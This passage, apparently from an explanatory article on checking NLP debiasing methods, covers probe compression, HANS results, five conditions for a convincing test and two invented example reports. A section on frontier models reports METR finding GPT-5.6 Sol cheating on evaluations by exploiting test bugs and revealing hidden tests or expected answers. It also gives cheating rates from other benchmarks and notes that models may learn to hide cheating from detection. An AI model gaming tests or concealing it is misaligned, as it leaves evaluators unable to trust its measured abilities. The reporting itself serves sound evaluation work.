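where $L_{\text{online}}$ is the number of bits needed to transmit the probe's correct answers when the probe helps to predict them, and $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is the number needed without its help. For 1,000 yes-or-no answers, $L_{\text{uniform}}$ is 1,000 bits. A compression of 3.2 means that about 313 bits are enough, and a compression of 4.7 reduces this to 213.

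The table shows results for models trained on MNLI. The last column gives their accuracy on HANS items where the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise but doesn't follow from it. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five seeds. The product of experts and debiased focal loss results come from training the main model together with a weak model, TinyBERT.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | HANS, cue misleads |
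|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 64.9% | – |
| Before fine-tuning | 1.9 | 80.9% | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 91.3% | 6.5 ± 3.0% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.3 | 93.4% | 18.4 ± 5.9% |
| Product of experts | 4.3 | 94.3% | 27.2 ± 5.2% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.7 | 95.1% | 57.6 ± 9.6% |

The cue was easiest to read in the model that relied on it least. Strengthening the debiased focal loss by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 also made the cue easier to read. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) reports the same tendency and that only its own method made several cues harder to read.

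The evidence for this relationship is limited, and there are exceptions. Mendelson and Belinkov calculated correlations between robustness and compression for seven combinations of cue and dataset. Six were positive, but each covers only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant at the 5% level by itself. On SNLI, confidence regularization and one version of the debiased focal loss improved accuracy on HANS while making the cue harder to read.

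Mendelson and Belinkov note that it isn't necessarily bad if a probe can read a cue more easily. A model may have to register that two sentences share words before it can avoid being misled. Ravichander and colleagues object that a model doesn't necessarily use what a probe can read to make its predictions, so they measured predictions instead. A probe can still suggest which cues to test by removing them, as *UNMASK* does.

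### How to check a debiased model

Taken together, these experiments suggest five conditions for a convincing test:

1. *Report accuracy on easy and hard instances together.*
2. *Include a challenge set for a cue that the method didn't target.* For example, a team that discounts hypothesis-only cues can test on HANS. The slight drop that Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues saw there is what one would expect if the model had started to rely more on word overlap.
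3. *Train with several random seeds and report the spread.*
4. *Compare with a model trained on equally many examples.* This applies to any method that adds or removes data.
5. *Choose the method's settings without using the challenge set.* A separate set of balanced examples can serve instead.

The spread matters because results on challenge sets vary much more than ordinary accuracy. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, BERT's accuracy after ordinary training on SNLI had a standard deviation of 0.15 points on the usual test data and 6.87 on a challenge set. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, ordinary BERT scored 38.9 ± 18.8% on the HANS items where lexical overlap misleads. Confidence regularization scored 53.2 ± 14.2%. The gain of 14.3 points has a standard error of

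$$\sqrt{\frac{18.8^2}{5}+\frac{14.2^2}{5}}=10.5$$

points, so it could easily be chance. The best version of the debiased focal loss scored 75.3 ± 4.8%, and its gain is more than four standard errors.

Published studies have met each of these conditions, which shows that they are practical, but many studies miss at least one.

| Condition | Met by | Not met by |
|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard accuracy | Sanh and colleagues, who report both halves of HANS | Chew and Wang, who report only comments where the cue misleads |
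| Untargeted cue | Ravichander and colleagues, with the hidden cue | Shuieh and colleagues, who planted one regularity at a time |
| Several seeds with spread | Mendelson and Belinkov, with five seeds | Kavumba and colleagues, who report one score per meta-learned model |
| Equal data size | Le Bras and colleagues, with a random subset as large as the filtered one | Kavumba and colleagues, who had no ordinary baseline on the same 550 COPA items |
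| Settings chosen without the challenge set | Mendelson and Belinkov, for settings that earlier work had not reported | Clark and colleagues, who tuned their entropy penalty on the test set |

Ravichander and colleagues have the best test of whether a model switches to another cue, but they don't report how much their results vary across random seeds or how they chose the settings.

Even the second condition covers only known cues. Test data from a different source may lack some unknown cues, but testing on it can't guarantee that the model relies on none of them.

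### Shortcuts in tests of frontier models

The same problem affects tests of the most capable models, which can use flaws in the test as shortcuts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June while trying to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

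GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. For example, it found ways to reveal hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The evaluation result depends almost entirely on how one scores the cheating attempts.

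| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Its standard method is to count cheating as failure, but this gives the wrong result if the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success in all three calculations.

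To judge the model's ability, METR therefore also considered other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had provided, and the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, but METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

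Even with longer tests, evaluators still have to decide how to score a model that cheats. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These tasks should extend the range that METR can measure.

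Other organisations now measure cheating directly, and their results show why one test is not enough. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating probability of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 4.1% on a similar test by the security company Gray Swan. The tests use different tasks, so we can't infer from either figure how often the model would cheat elsewhere.

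A low rate of detected cheating can also mean that a model hides its cheating better. METR says it could be more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Two example reports

Suppose a team wants a model trained on MNLI to rely less on word overlap. People write 5,000 pairs in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, and the premise entails the hypothesis in half of them. The team adds these pairs to the model's training data and adds 5,000 ordinary pairs to a control model's. The team chooses its settings on 500 further balanced pairs, trains each model with five seeds and reports the following (invented) results.

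| Test | Control | With the new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3 ± 0.2% | 84.0 ± 0.3% |
| HANS, overlap gives the right answer | 96.0 ± 1.5% | 92.0 ± 2.0% |
| HANS, overlap gives the wrong answer | 32.0 ± 8.0% | 81.0 ± 4.0% |
| MNLI items that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong | 76.0 ± 0.6% | 76.4 ± 0.7% |

This report would justify the claim that the new pairs debiased the model with respect to word overlap. The gain of 49 points is about 12 standard errors, and the model does far better than guessing on both halves of HANS. The control rules out the larger training set as the cause. The last row shows no sign that the model has switched to cues in the hypothesis. The change reduces errors on overlapping pairs if overlap misleads in more than about 8% of them, by the earlier rule for weighing gains against losses. The report would not justify calling the model free of cues, since the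 team tested for only two kinds.

A second team reports that its method raised accuracy from 32% to 52% on the HANS items where relying on overlap leads to the wrong answer, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The team trained each model once, chose the settings that did best on those same HANS items, and reports no other results.

This report would not justify the claim. If the standard deviation between runs is 8 points, as it was for the first team's control, a difference of 20 points between two single runs is less than two standard errors, and choosing the settings on the test items inflates that difference. A model that guessed whenever the words overlapped would also score about 50% on these items. It would score about 50% on the other half of HANS too, but the team doesn't report that half. The steady accuracy on MNLI doesn't rule out such guessing, because pairs with this overlap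 make up less than 1% of MNLI's training data by McCoy and colleagues' count. If they are as rare in the test data, a fall from 96% to 50% on them would lower overall accuracy by less than half a point.
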